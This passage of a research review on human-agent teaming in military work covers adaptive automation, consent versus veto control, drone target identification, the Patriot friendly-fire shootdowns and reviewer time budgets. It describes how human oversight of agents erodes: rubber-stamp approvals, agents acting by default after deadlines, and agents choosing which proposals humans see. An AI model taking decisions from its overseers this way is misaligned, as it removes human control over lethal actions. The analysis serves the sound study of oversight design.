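Users can redirect the software most easily near the end of the process, when they can choose a different aircraft from the one it ranks first or drop the target. Probasco writes that earlier in the process, users can choose which algorithms to apply to the data. Neither choice amounts to the analyst's order in the convoy example, which moved 60 doubtful flags up the queue because she had information the detector lacked.

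In Maven, people and agents therefore seem to share decisions about how to strike a target more fully than decisions about which pictures deserve attention. Designers could narrow this gap without much new technology. The analyst's screen could show how many flags she is unlikely to reach, with a sample of them, and let her raise the priority of a road, a type of vehicle or an old report that worries her. It should also show what each change pushes down, because moving the convoy's road to the front would delay 60 other pictures, one of which may also show a launcher.

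## Does flexible automation improve the joint result?

Letting an analyst move a road up the queue is worthwhile only if it helps her and the software find more launchers together. To test this, experimenters have to choose a baseline. Comparing with manual work shows whether automation helps at all, comparing with fixed automation shows whether flexibility adds anything, and comparing with the agent working alone shows whether the human still improves the result. In the DEFACTO fire simulation, the human often didn't improve the result when there were ten engines to direct.

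Besides task performance, researchers measure how well the human follows the situation, how heavy her workload is and how the team copes when the agent fails. One of these measures can improve while another gets worse. An operator who has handed over most of her work to the agent will probably report a low workload, but she may be slow to notice that it has picked the wrong target.

### Help that comes only when it is needed

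Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo compare adaptive automation with manual work and fixed automation in the experiment with a drone, a ground vehicle and a map of changing icons. In the manual condition, participants identified every target in the drone's pictures themselves. In the static condition, software took over this task for everyone. In the adaptive condition, it took over only for participants who had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map. The experimenters ran each condition with an easier and a harder radio task.

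Before the software came on, participants noticed about the same number of changes in all three conditions. Afterwards, they noticed significantly more with either kind of automation than without it, and more with adaptive than with static automation. Their answers to questions about the threat from enemy units followed the same pattern. They rated their workload lower with both kinds of automation than in the manual condition.

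The advantage over static automation is surprising, because the adaptive software helped only some of the people whom the static software would have helped, so the improvement probably didn't come from more help. Participants who were coping well may do worse when software takes work away from them, as high-scoring players seemed to do in the Toulouse firefighting game. Alternatively, any change in the division of work, whatever triggers it, may make people pay more attention.

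Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, tested the second explanation. The level of automation changed with the participant's performance in one group and with elapsed time in the other. The groups did not differ significantly in performance. This weakens the case for elaborate triggers, since a timer is much simpler to build than a system that monitors the operator.

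However, the group with the performance trigger also had significantly more changes of level, so the groups differed in more than the trigger. Ruff and colleagues recommend a follow-up with a yoked design, in which participants are paired. One member's performance would set the changes, and the other would receive the same changes at the same moments, regardless of their own performance.

The evidence on workload shows more clearly when automation helps. In their 1997 experiment with military air traffic controllers, Hilburn and colleagues provided software advice on descent paths all the time, only in light traffic, or only in heavy traffic. Measurements of the controllers' pupils and heartbeat showed significantly lower workload when the advice came only in heavy traffic than in the other two conditions. Kaber and Riley (1999) used a second task to gauge how busy participants were, and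 found that computer help triggered by this measure improved performance on the main task of acquiring targets.

Flexible automation sometimes raises a person's workload on purpose, so an increase should not always count as a failure. *SAHRTA* (2020) describes a system that estimates a person's workload and reallocates tasks to keep it moderate. The researchers tested it with NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a set of simulated cockpit tasks. When participants had too little to do, the system gave them a tracking task, which raised their workload as intended. Another increase was a side effect, because the system alerted participants to problems with sounds, which gave them more to listen to. Performance was lowest without adaptation.

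### When managing the automation takes too much work

Adaptable automation leaves these changes to the operator. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo cite preliminary evidence from 2005 that people who supervise several vehicles benefit from being able to delegate tasks to software. They add that researchers still need to find out whether the benefits hold under high workload and stress, when a soldier would most want to delegate.

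People are poor judges of when they need help. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) cites research by Horrey and colleagues showing that people tend to be overconfident and inaccurate in estimating their own performance and workload. It also cites de Winter and Hancock (2021), who reported that adaptable automation produced only a limited improvement in overall performance. Stressing the weaknesses of adaptable automation helps the paper's case for its own adaptive system, but overconfidence would be a problem for any system that waits for the operator to ask for help.

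None of these studies directly compares adaptive and adaptable control, but a simple calculation shows what the result would depend on. Suppose software can take over a task that needs 10 seconds of the operator's attention every minute. With adaptable control, she spends 30 seconds in total handing the task over and taking it back. An adaptive system does both for her, but she spends 5 seconds reading its announcement, and the system takes some time to detect that she is overloaded. The table shows how many seconds of attention each arrangement saves during a busy spell.

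| Length of busy spell | Operator delegates at once | Software steps in after 1 minute | Software steps in after 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | −10 | 5 | −5 |
| 5 minutes | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 70 | 85 | 55 |

In a two-minute spell, delegating takes more attention than it saves, so the operator would do better to carry on by hand. Slow software doesn't help either, because it interrupts her after the rush has ended. In longer spells, adaptable control saves more than the slow system but less than the fast one, provided she delegates at once. If overconfidence makes her wait three minutes, her saving in the ten-minute spell falls from 70 seconds to 40, which is less than the slow system saves.

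The benefit of delegating also depends heavily on the operator's handling time. If handing the task over and taking it back took only 5 seconds in total, delegating would be worthwhile in any spell longer than half a minute. Whether adaptable automation helps at all can therefore depend on keeping calls short, like the plays in IMPACT. The calculation leaves out the operator's surprise at a change, which could make adaptive automation less attractive than it appears in the table.

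### What RoboLeader added, and for whom

RoboLeader, the Army's supervising agent, reduces handling time by making one proposal for many machines. In the first experiment that Barnes and colleagues summarise, participants using RoboLeader rerouted up to eight robots around unexpected obstacles faster than participants working by hand. Because the comparison was with manual work, it shows that the agent saved time but not how much the human contributed.

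The second experiment, in which RoboLeader was right either 60 or 90 percent of the time, compared a version prone to false alarms with a version prone to missing problems. Contrary to earlier research, participants scanned for targets better with the version prone to false alarms. But they knew more about what was on the map with the version prone to missing problems, so that version would have seemed better if the experiment had measured only awareness of the map.

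In the third experiment, four robots tried to trap a moving vehicle. When RoboLeader did all the planning, its solution was correct 86 percent of the time. When the human chose where each robot should end up and RoboLeader worked out how to trap the target, the solution was correct 96 percent of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that the pair does better than the agent alone. Adding a display that showed how far the robots had strayed from the ideal plan made little difference, probably because participants could already see enough on the map.

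In later studies, the operator was in a convoy, supervising a drone, a driverless ground vehicle and a crewed one while also watching for threats all around her own vehicle. According to Barnes, Chen and Hill, short text giving RoboLeader's reasons for a new route reduced misuse, while unnecessary information hurt performance.

This seems to conflict with the base-defence experiments, where participants made better choices when they saw more of the agent's reasoning, forecasts and uncertainty. But judging the agent's plans was the main task in base defence, whereas the convoy operator had to look away from possible attackers to read an explanation. The content of the messages may also matter, because a forecast that distinguishes two plans helps an operator choose between them, while details that wouldn't change her choice only take time to read. Designers should therefore probably show the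 convoy operator the main reason for a new route and let her ask for the rest.

Some people worked with RoboLeader much better than others. Across the studies, the differences were related to gaming experience, spatial ability and people's confidence that they could control their own attention. Participants who were more confident of their attention control did better with the version that missed problems, and experienced gamers were better at trapping the moving vehicle. Barnes, Chen and Hill conclude that training and decision support should suit the individual. An arrangement that helps the average participant may still be wrong for a particular operator, and a laboratory that recruits many gamers may get better results than an army would.

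### What happens when the advice is wrong

How a team copes with the agent's mistakes depends partly on what kind of help the agent gives. Rovira and colleagues (2007), whose work Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe, extended the earlier air-defence experiment on information and recommendations. Participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and choose a friendly unit to attack it. One form listed the possible pairings with facts such as distances and left the choice to the participant. The other forms ranked all the pairings, showed the top three, or showed only the best one. The aid was right 80 or 60 percent of the time.

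When the aid was right, recommendations improved accuracy more than information did, and recommending a single best choice helped most. Reliable recommendations also made decisions significantly faster. When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three forms of recommendation, but not with information alone. Accuracy fell most with the aid that was right 80 percent of the time, probably because participants had less reason to doubt it.

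This result matters for systems that offer a short list, including the Rotterdam firefighting robot and the strike options in Maven. In this experiment, even a ranked list of every option failed to protect participants from bad advice, so designers may not be able to keep the operator thinking just by offering three options instead of one. The ranking may be the problem, because it shows the operator which option the software rates highest. If so, an unordered list might preserve more of her judgement, though she would take longer to choose.

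### Approving a decision or overriding it

Researchers at the University of Central Florida studied which kind of control gives the human the best chance of correcting the agent. In the second of their Army-sponsored experiments on safety, pedestrians crossed the path of a simulated robot, and the correct response depended on rules of engagement and the story behind each scene. For example, the robot might have to keep moving if intelligence suggested an ambush. Barnes and colleagues describe three arrangements:

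- **Full autonomy:** the software chose the response and carried it out.
- **Management by consent:** the software stopped the robot and suggested a response, which the participant had to approve or change.
- **Management by exception:** the software carried out its chosen response unless the participant overrode it.

The software chose correctly either 60 or 90 percent of the time. Overall, participants got significantly more responses right with management by exception than with management by consent or full autonomy. With management by exception, they overrode many of the less reliable software's mistakes and did almost as well as full autonomy when the software was more reliable. With management by consent, they more often replaced the more reliable software's correct responses with wrong ones. They still trusted management by consent more than full autonomy, so their trust did not reliably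 reflect their performance.

A formula shows why the same operator can help one agent and harm another. Let a be the share of decisions the agent gets right, c the share of its mistakes that the human corrects, and w the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly changes. The share of decisions that human and agent get right together is:

J = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

The human improves on the agent alone only if (1 − a)c > aw, or equivalently c/w > a/(1 − a). If the agent is right 60 percent of the time, she has to correct its mistakes at more than 1.5 times the rate at which she spoils its correct decisions. That ratio has to be more than 9 if the agent is right 90 percent of the time, and more than 99 if it is right 99 percent of the time.

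Suppose an operator corrects 60 percent of an agent's mistakes and spoils 10 percent of its correct decisions. With the 60 percent agent, the pair gets 78 percent of decisions right. With the 90 percent agent, the pair gets 87 percent right, slightly fewer than the agent alone. As agents become more accurate, operators will therefore find it harder to raise the number of correct decisions, and the case for involving them will depend more on which mistakes they prevent. The operator's ratio of the share of mistakes corrected to the share of correct decisions spoiled is 6, and with the 90 percent agent she needs a ratio of 9. If a mistake by the agent does 20 times as much harm as spoiling a correct decision, the ratio she needs falls to 0.45, and her involvement is clearly worthwhile.

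### Four drones and one operator

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, compared a similar range of arrangements with more machines. Participants worked with four simulated drones to find enemy soldiers along several roads, then chose the safest road for a supply convoy. The analysis covered 41 people with an average age of 24, more than half of whom had never flown a drone. Each completed four five-minute missions, one at each level of automation.

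The drones always flew themselves and photographed possible targets. In the manual condition, the participant decided whether each target was friendly, neutral or an enemy. In the advice condition, the drone's software suggested an answer. In the consent condition, the software filled in the answer and waited for her to confirm it. In the veto condition, it filed the answer under "solved", and she could review and change it later. Because the software acted first, the veto condition corresponds to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, not to a true veto at level 6.

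| Average result | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose the wrong road | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Consent and veto were significantly better than manual and advice for accuracy, workload and stress. Advice was hardly better than no help, because participants still had to study each picture and enter an answer. They also rated it the least effective of the four. Accuracy improved only modestly from manual to consent, by about one more target per mission.

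The study by Rebensky and colleagues allows an estimate of how the drones would have done alone. In each mission, they missed two targets and mislabelled two of those they found, so they would have got about 83 to 85 percent right, depending on whether there were 24 or 26 targets (the paper gives both numbers). This is about the same as the manual condition. Under consent and veto, the human and the drones together did roughly four to six points better than this estimate. This is some of the clearest evidence that the joint result can exceed what the agent achieves by itself, though the gain is small and is only an estimate, because the study did not test the drones alone.

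The accuracy figures do not show an important difference between consent and veto. In the veto condition, participants left the most mislabelled targets uncorrected and found the fewest of the targets that the drones had missed. Rebensky and colleagues therefore prefer consent for identifying targets. The results for the choice of road also favour consent, but they are too few to be strong evidence. Even the largest difference, four wrong choices against none, would arise by chance about one time in eight.

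The Florida study supported letting the software act unless the human intervened, whereas this one supports asking the operator first. The difference is most likely due to what the operators saw. The Florida participants watched for one kind of event and could override the response as it happened. The drone operators had four camera feeds to watch, and nothing prompted them to open the "solved" list. If so, override control works when each decision comes to the operator's attention and works badly when she has to look for it. An experiment could test this by making the drones' doubtful answers flash on the screen. Rebensky and colleagues propose a similar aid, confidence ratings that show which answers need review.

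Two features of the drone study make its results harder to apply to soldiers. The researchers told participants beforehand that the drones would be about 90 percent reliable, but few operators could know how reliable their drones would be against a new enemy disguise. The researchers also removed six people from the analysis for unusual levels of trust or for taking unusually many or few pictures by hand. Some such removals are normal, but military designers have to plan for operators who trust the agent far too much or far too little.

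Neither study changed the level of automation during a mission, so the results help a designer choose a starting level but don't show that switching levels would work better than staying at the best one. Rebensky and colleagues suggest switching between advice and consent as workload changes, but their experiment did not test this.

### A faultless agent that gets in the way

So far, the agent's errors have caused most of the trouble, but Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, programmed an agent that never made a mistake. Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology played a computer game with it. Each student and the agent had to deliver coloured blocks from nine rooms to a drop zone in a set order of colours. The players could not see each other, and each could see only the blocks in the room they were in.

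Every student played at four levels of agent autonomy. At the lowest, the student directed each of the agent's steps, such as entering a room or picking up a block. At the second, one command covered several steps. At the third, the student could tell the agent to find or deliver a block of a given colour, and the agent chose where to search. At the highest, the student gave a single command to achieve the goal, and the agent decided everything else. The agent reported when it had finished a task, but not what it had seen or what it would do next.

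More autonomy made the agent less demanding to work with, and students gave it fewer commands. But they found it harder to know what it was doing and to predict what it would do. At the highest level, student and agent sometimes carried blocks of the same colour, so one of them made a wasted trip. The agent also blocked the student from entering a room far more often than at any other level. Students lost ten blocks by dropping them in the hallway or delivering them in the wrong order. Five of these losses happened at the highest level and three at the lowest, where students were busiest giving commands.

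The effect on speed is much less certain. Average completion times seemed to get worse at the highest level of autonomy, but the differences between levels were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues point out that 83 percent of students were fastest at a level other than the highest. With four levels, chance alone would put that figure at 75 percent if autonomy had no effect on speed. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that coordination got worse, but only weak evidence that the team took longer.

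The study also shows that how busy an agent is can be a misleading measure of team performance. The agent spent much less time idle as its autonomy increased, but the team entered about as many rooms and delivered about as many blocks at every level. A buyer who looked only at idle time would have chosen the highest level, while 63 percent of the students thought they performed best at the third. Claims about how many detections or recommendations a military system produces have the same weakness.

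Johnson and colleagues attribute the problems to a lack of support for interdependence, meaning the ways each player's actions affect the other's. They deliberately left this support out. The natural next test would keep the highest level of autonomy but have the agent announce which colour it was fetching and which room it was about to enter. If the collisions and duplicated trips then disappeared, the cause would be poor communication rather than autonomy itself. Two machines that search the same strip of a minefield waste time in the same way, however well each one detects mines.

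### How far the results apply

Two recent reviews take a broader view, but neither calculates an average effect of flexible automation. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 studies with human participants. It concludes that teams work best when people can predict what the AI will do and adjust its autonomy as the task changes. However, only 24 of the studies were mainly about performance, and only eight were mainly about autonomy. About 19 percent used games or entertainment, while 12 percent concerned aviation or the military. The methods varied so much that the reviewers did not formally grade the studies' quality, so a weak experiment could influence their conclusions as much as a strong one.

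Some of the studies they describe found no benefit or even harm. In one, teams with an AI teammate performed worse than all-human teams. In a navigation and rescue task by Zhao and colleagues, instructions that adapted to the user did not improve performance overall, although people were less confused and frustrated when the instructions' complexity matched their knowledge. This fits the Army's findings on individual differences, since an adaptation that helps one person may not help another.

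Bansal and colleagues found that an update could make an AI more accurate but make the human-AI team perform worse. Users had learned when the old version tended to fail, and the update made that knowledge wrong. The same could happen in the British mine-detection trial, where operators can retrain the software in the field. For example, if soldiers had learned that the detector overlooks mines in long grass, they would need to be told that the new version has a different weakness.

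After an AI fails, people's trust in it also seems to take longer to recover than its accuracy. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe an experiment in which people quickly lost trust in an AI's advice when it became less accurate. When its accuracy returned to normal, their trust recovered only partly, and they continued to rely on it less than before. A team whose drones performed badly in the morning may therefore ignore good advice in the afternoon. None of the experiments on levels of automation lasted long enough to show how much this matters on a real mission.

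Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in their 2025 review of human-computer interaction papers. The papers concentrate on how teams divide roles and coordinate work, and far fewer deal with how a team forms or improves over a long period. Most of what researchers know therefore comes from people who have only just started working with their agent.

It isn't clear whether testing students on short missions makes the results too favourable or too unfavourable. Soldiers who train with an agent for months should learn its habits and may correct its mistakes more often than students do. They may also get bored on a long watch and check it less, but a five-minute mission is too short to show this. The laboratory agents were also simpler, with fixed error rates such as 60 or 90 percent. Real errors often come in clusters, for example when the weather changes or the enemy adopts a new disguise.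 An operator who has seen the agent succeed all week may be least prepared to doubt it when a cluster begins.

Language-model agents may change some of these results. Wang and colleagues cover papers up to 2024, and Kargarnovin and colleagues searched up to August 2025, so neither review can show how well people work with the agents of 2026. An agent that can describe its plans in ordinary language would easily fix the silence that caused trouble in the block game. But it could also recreate the convoy operator's problem by giving her more to read than she has time for. Like RoboLeader's, its explanations would need to help her reject wrong advice without slowing down her other work.

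These studies include fewer trials outside the laboratory than simulations. One exception is the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, the Army's adaptive aid for helicopter pilots, which passed rigorous simulator and flight tests, according to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo. Those tests showed that an adaptive system can work in a real aircraft. Showing that it improves the joint result would require the same pilots to also fly comparable missions with a good fixed division of work, including some missions in which the aid gives bad advice.

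## When does the human stop deciding in practice?

An aid can pass its flight tests and still leave a crew with less control in combat than its designers intended. The crew keeps formal authority because the rules require someone to approve or cancel each action, but that authority matters only if the person would stop a bad action the agent proposes. She may not, because she has too little time or too many machines to watch, or because a long run of good advice has led her to stop checking. Control may also return to her without warning, or the agent may already have discarded the option she would have chosen.

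### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. On the third day of the war, it identified a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait as an enemy missile and fired, killing both crew members, according to Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots*. About a week and a half later, it made the same mistake with a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot. The people supervising the system had deferred to its analysis.

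Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, reports that 18 percent of Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft. This matches Breaking Defense's count of two allied aircraft hit in 11 launches.

The crews had little evidence for challenging the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, investigated Patriot's performance. According to SpaceNews, the board found that the systems for telling friend from enemy had performed poorly, and that soldiers could not combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. The board also concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. This would have helped only if the operators had also received better information.

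The crews' training mattered too. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* describes how an Army Research Laboratory team traced the crews' apparent failings to decisions that software engineers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Hawley later wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "de facto fully automated".

Training can mislead a crew about how far to trust software. Suppose the software labels every missile correctly but also labels one in 1,000 friendly aircraft as a missile. In an exercise with 50 missiles and 50 friendly aircraft, almost every missile label is correct. In a war where 2,000 friendly aircraft fly past for each enemy missile, two out of three missile labels are wrong. The software mislabels friendly aircraft at the same rate in both cases, but a crew that learned to trust its missile labels in the exercise would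 trust them far too much in the war.

The evidence on Patriot's automation is mixed. MIT Technology Review reports that the board still called the system a "substantial success" because it had shot down eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth. CNAS (2017), the think tank that published Hawley's later report, attributes the two aircraft shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. A crew that checked every target more slowly might have spared the aircraft but let some of the missiles through.

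### Seventy-two seconds for each recommendation

Patriot crews made few engagements, whereas a targeting staff may have to judge hundreds of proposals an hour. The Army hopes to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, and a team of about 20 people used Maven in exercises. These figures come from different settings, so combining them illustrates the time available but does not describe a real shift.

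If twenty reviewers split 1,000 recommendations an hour and have no other duties, they have 72 seconds for each one. If messages, briefings and breaks take up a third of their time, they have 48 seconds. If they spend all their time reviewing but half of the hour's recommendations arrive within ten minutes, they have 24 seconds for each of those.

Suppose a proper check takes four minutes, because the reviewer has to open the original picture, see how old it is, look for civilians and compare another source. The team can then properly check 300 recommendations an hour, and would need 67 reviewers to check all 1,000. The table shows other ways to use the 20 reviewers' time.

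| Arrangement | Reviews per hour | Time for each review | What goes unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 1,000 | 72 seconds | Details that take longer to verify |
| Review a random fifth | 200 | 6 minutes | 800 recommendations |
| Review related items in groups of four | 250 | 4 minutes 48 seconds | Some differences within each group |
| Review only the agent's top 300 | 300 | 4 minutes | 700 recommendations that the agent ranked lower |

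Random sampling is a good way to monitor the agent but a poor way to stop individual mistakes. If 5 percent of the recommendations are wrong, the sample contains about ten of the 50 bad ones each hour. Reviewers who recognise 80 percent of those ten stop eight, and the other 42 go through. But if a change in the weather triples the agent's error rate, the reviewers will start finding about 24 mistakes an hour instead of eight and know that something has gone wrong.

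Grouping works well when the items belong together, as with four pictures of the same convoy. It is dangerous when the agent groups an ambulance with three military lorries, because one approval then covers all four vehicles.

Under stricter ranking, humans still decide on every action if the 700 lower-ranked recommendations lapse, but the team loses most of the speed it wanted from the agent. If those recommendations go ahead without approval, the agent has decided which of its own proposals a human will see.

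### How many machines one person can supervise

A person who supervises vehicles has a similar time limit, which depends on their neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). If she attends to them in turn, the number she can serve is:

N = 1 + NT/IT

If each robot runs alone for nine minutes and then needs the operator for one minute, N is ten, as in the earlier example. If she also needs half a minute to remember what each robot was doing, the limit falls to seven.

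The formula assumes that demands are predictable, but Barnes, Chen and Hill warned that in combat they often are not. It also assumes that neglect time, the time each vehicle can safely run alone, stays stable, but an ambush shortens it.

The table's estimates of the effect come from a standard queueing model. Each machine stops when it needs the operator and stays stopped until she has dealt with it. She takes an average of one minute per stop, and running and handling times both follow exponential distributions.

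| Machines | Average neglect time | Average wait for her attention | Average number of machines stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 0.7 |
| 10 | 9 minutes | 2.0 minutes | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 7.0 |

Ten machines that can each work for nine minutes without human attention (their "neglect time") would never have to wait for the operator if they took turns perfectly. If they need attention at random times, each waits two minutes on average. If fighting then cuts the neglect time to three minutes, seven of the ten machines are standing still at any moment.

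Designers may try to solve this by letting each agent decide for itself if she has not answered within two minutes. In the last case in the table, the agents would ask about two questions a minute and she could answer only one, so the agents would make about half of the decisions, even though the rules and her title had not changed. The deadline may rarely matter on a quiet day, but it can transfer much of her authority to the agents during an attack.

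### After a run of good advice

A reviewer with enough time may still stop checking, because almost every careful check confirms the agent's answer. If she reviews 50 recommendations an hour and the agent is wrong 1 percent of the time, she gets a wrong one about once every two hours.

An hour without mistakes is also weaker evidence of an agent's reliability than it seems. If an agent makes 50 correct recommendations in a row, its true error rate could still be almost 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

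This kind of complacency is part of what researchers call automation bias, the unwarranted reliance on automation that the Patriot investigators described. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, concludes from a case study that system interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. It recommends consistent design, especially for systems likely to be upgraded, because a pilot's habits may no longer fit the system after a change.

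### Sudden handovers and short lists

A long period of good automation makes a sudden handover harder. Suppose an agent has flown a drone for 40 minutes when the drone loses its satellite navigation signal. The agent returns control to the operator 20 seconds before the drone would cross a border. If she needs 25 seconds to work out what is happening, she cannot keep the drone from crossing, even though she has full authority over it.

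A better design would warn her when the signal first weakens and make the drone circle if she doesn't respond. Neither measure requires her to watch the drone constantly. The warning gives her time to understand the situation, and the circling keeps her choice open until she does.

The human can also lose control before seeing any options. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that AI advice often automates a decision that its designers meant only to support. The human then risks becoming a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less. For example, an agent might narrow 40 possible routes to three and include the best route 80 percent of the time. A supervisor who chooses only from that list will find the best route at most 80 percent of the time, even if she always picks the best one listed.

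An agent's plans are harder to check than its identifications of objects. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article published by the US Army War College, points out that an operator can in principle verify whether a machine has identified a vehicle correctly, though perhaps not in the moment. The article treats language models that help with intelligence analysis and operational planning as a different challenge. If an agent leaves out a plan, the commander may never learn how that plan would have turned out.

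### Whether medics delegate to someone who shares their priorities

People may also give up a decision willingly. In the Moment, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, studies whether medics are more willing to delegate triage, the choice of whom to treat first, to a decision-maker that shares their priorities. DARPA (2022) planned to show triage professionals decisions made by an AI aligned with human priorities, an ordinary AI and a human, without saying which was which, and then ask which one they would delegate to.

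Britain's Dstl used the programme's methods in October 2025 trials at Merville Barracks in Colchester and Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes how researchers measured participants' priorities, first in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. A medic might treat an injured victim before an injured attacker, for example, or favour a casualty from a similar military background. An AI then imitated a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or did not. Participants, who learned only afterwards that this medic was an AI, reviewed its decisions and judged whether they trusted it enough to delegate.

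Dstl's March 2026 account gives no results, and UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reported that the analysis was still under way. However, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, who evaluate the programme for DARPA, reports results from 64 US military medical staff. Most of them were probably combat medics, since combat medics made up 52 of the 75 people recruited.

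In a forced choice, the Americans picked an AI aligned with their priorities over a baseline AI 85 percent of the time. They also tended to put more trust in decision-makers whose priorities were closer to their own, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was about 0.22, so shared priorities accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in trust.

The medics behind the 85 percent figure had to choose one of the two options, so the figure doesn't show that they would delegate to an AI at all. In a civilian study, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people chose among three AI advisors after seeing their answers to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for family. For new tasks, participants rejected all three advisors in 12 percent of choices about which one to take advice from, and in 38 percent of choices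 about which one should act on their behalf. Medics under fire may be more willing to delegate than people with a family dilemma, but a military trial should still let them reject every option.

Hiding the AI was a sensible way to isolate the effect of shared priorities. In service, however, medics would know they were dealing with an AI, and some would trust it more or less for that reason. The trials also used situations without a correct answer, so they can measure willingness to delegate but not whether delegating was wise. A medic may trust an AI because it copies her priorities, but it may also repeat her mistakes.

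Explanations may strengthen this effect. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), another study for the programme, showed simulated triage decisions to 263 civilians without medical training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI had made the same choice as the participant. Trust was lower without explanations, but not significantly so (p = 0.10). Explanations had the greatest effect when the participant already agreed with the AI. If this also holds for medics, explanations would reassure them most when they already agree with the AI and so are least likely to look for a mistake.

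These triage studies cannot measure the rate of over-reliance because nobody can say which decisions participants should have rejected. Verhagen's firefighting experiment comes closer to measuring it. Participants took back only about 27 percent of the sensitive decisions that an agent had kept.

### What military experts find credible

In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) surveyed 12 employees of the American company Sonalysts, who had military backgrounds and command-and-control experience, about what would make them trust an agent. Three said they would trust it if they understood its decision logic. Two mentioned a history of good performance, and two wanted the agent to signal when a problem was outside its limits. Respondents said erratic actions, surprises and faulty information would damage their trust.

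The experts also rated features for a simulator in which researchers could study human-agent teams. On a five-point scale, they gave 4.67 to an agent that reports its progress and changes of state, and 4.50 to one that accepts new guidance as priorities change. They gave 4.25 both to following a chain of command and to warning teammates when failure is likely. Of the agent's features, they disagreed most about whether humans and agents should be able to swap roles.

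Twelve people from one company cannot represent military opinion, and they had little or no experience with agents. Their answers are most useful as a list of things to test. For example, a good record gives a new user a reason to trust an agent, but the long runs of correct advice behind that record also discourage checking. The warnings the participants asked for could counteract this, as long as the agent can detect its own limits. Patriot would not have warned its crews about the Tornado if it had classified the aircraft as a missile with high confidence.

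### Testing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to require a human to review every recommendation. Having to approve each answer helped people catch mistakes in the drone experiment, but led them to spoil more correct responses in the Florida robot experiment. Neither study lasted long enough to show whether confirmation becomes a reflex. A reviewer with 72 seconds for each can easily approve 50 recommendations an hour without judging any of them.

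Adding a second reader may not help much if it leaves each reader less time. Suppose one reader with 72 seconds per recommendation catches 60 percent of the bad ones. If the same 20 people have to read every recommendation twice, with a different reader each time, each reader has 36 seconds. If a reader catches only 40 percent at that speed, the two together catch 64 percent, provided their mistakes are independent. That is only slightly better than one reader with 72 seconds, and it would be worse if each caught less than about 37 percent.

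The readers' mistakes probably won't be independent if both look at the same outdated photograph, or if the second can see that the first approved. The second reader should therefore use a different source where possible and decide before seeing the first reader's answer. An agent could also argue against the recommendation. Park and colleagues found that people seeking advice most often chose an advisor that reasoned from their own values but recommended the opposite decision (40 percent of selections). This suggests that reviewers might accept such an agent, but not that it would improve their decisions.

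Training with agent failures addresses one of the causes the Army team identified after the Patriot shootdowns. Crews could practise with wrong labels, missing data and many more friendly aircraft than missiles. Supervisors could also plant mistakes in reviewers' daily work and remove them before they take effect. For the reviewer who meets one real mistake every two hours, two planted mistakes an hour would raise the total to five in two hours, and the planted ones would take only about 4 percent of her time.

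This would keep her checking and measure how many mistakes she catches. But too many planted failures could push reviewers into disuse, where they reject good advice. In the experiment where an AI's accuracy dropped and then returned to normal, people's trust recovered only partly. Practice with last year's failures also may not help reviewers catch new ones.

A limit on pace would stop the agent from sending more recommendations than the team can check. If a proper check takes four minutes, the limit for 20 people is 300 an hour. When there are too few reviewers, the commander then sees a queue instead of hurried approvals that look normal in the records. She can add reviewers, drop less important targets or accept the delay. But some targets will move before anyone reviews them, and the limit is no use against a missile that will hit within seconds.

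Direct tests of all four remedies in realistic military work are scarce. A useful trial would give trained crews the same stream of recommendations under each remedy, with the same total staff time, and count the mistakes they stopped, the correct recommendations they rejected and the opportunities they lost.

### When limited review does better

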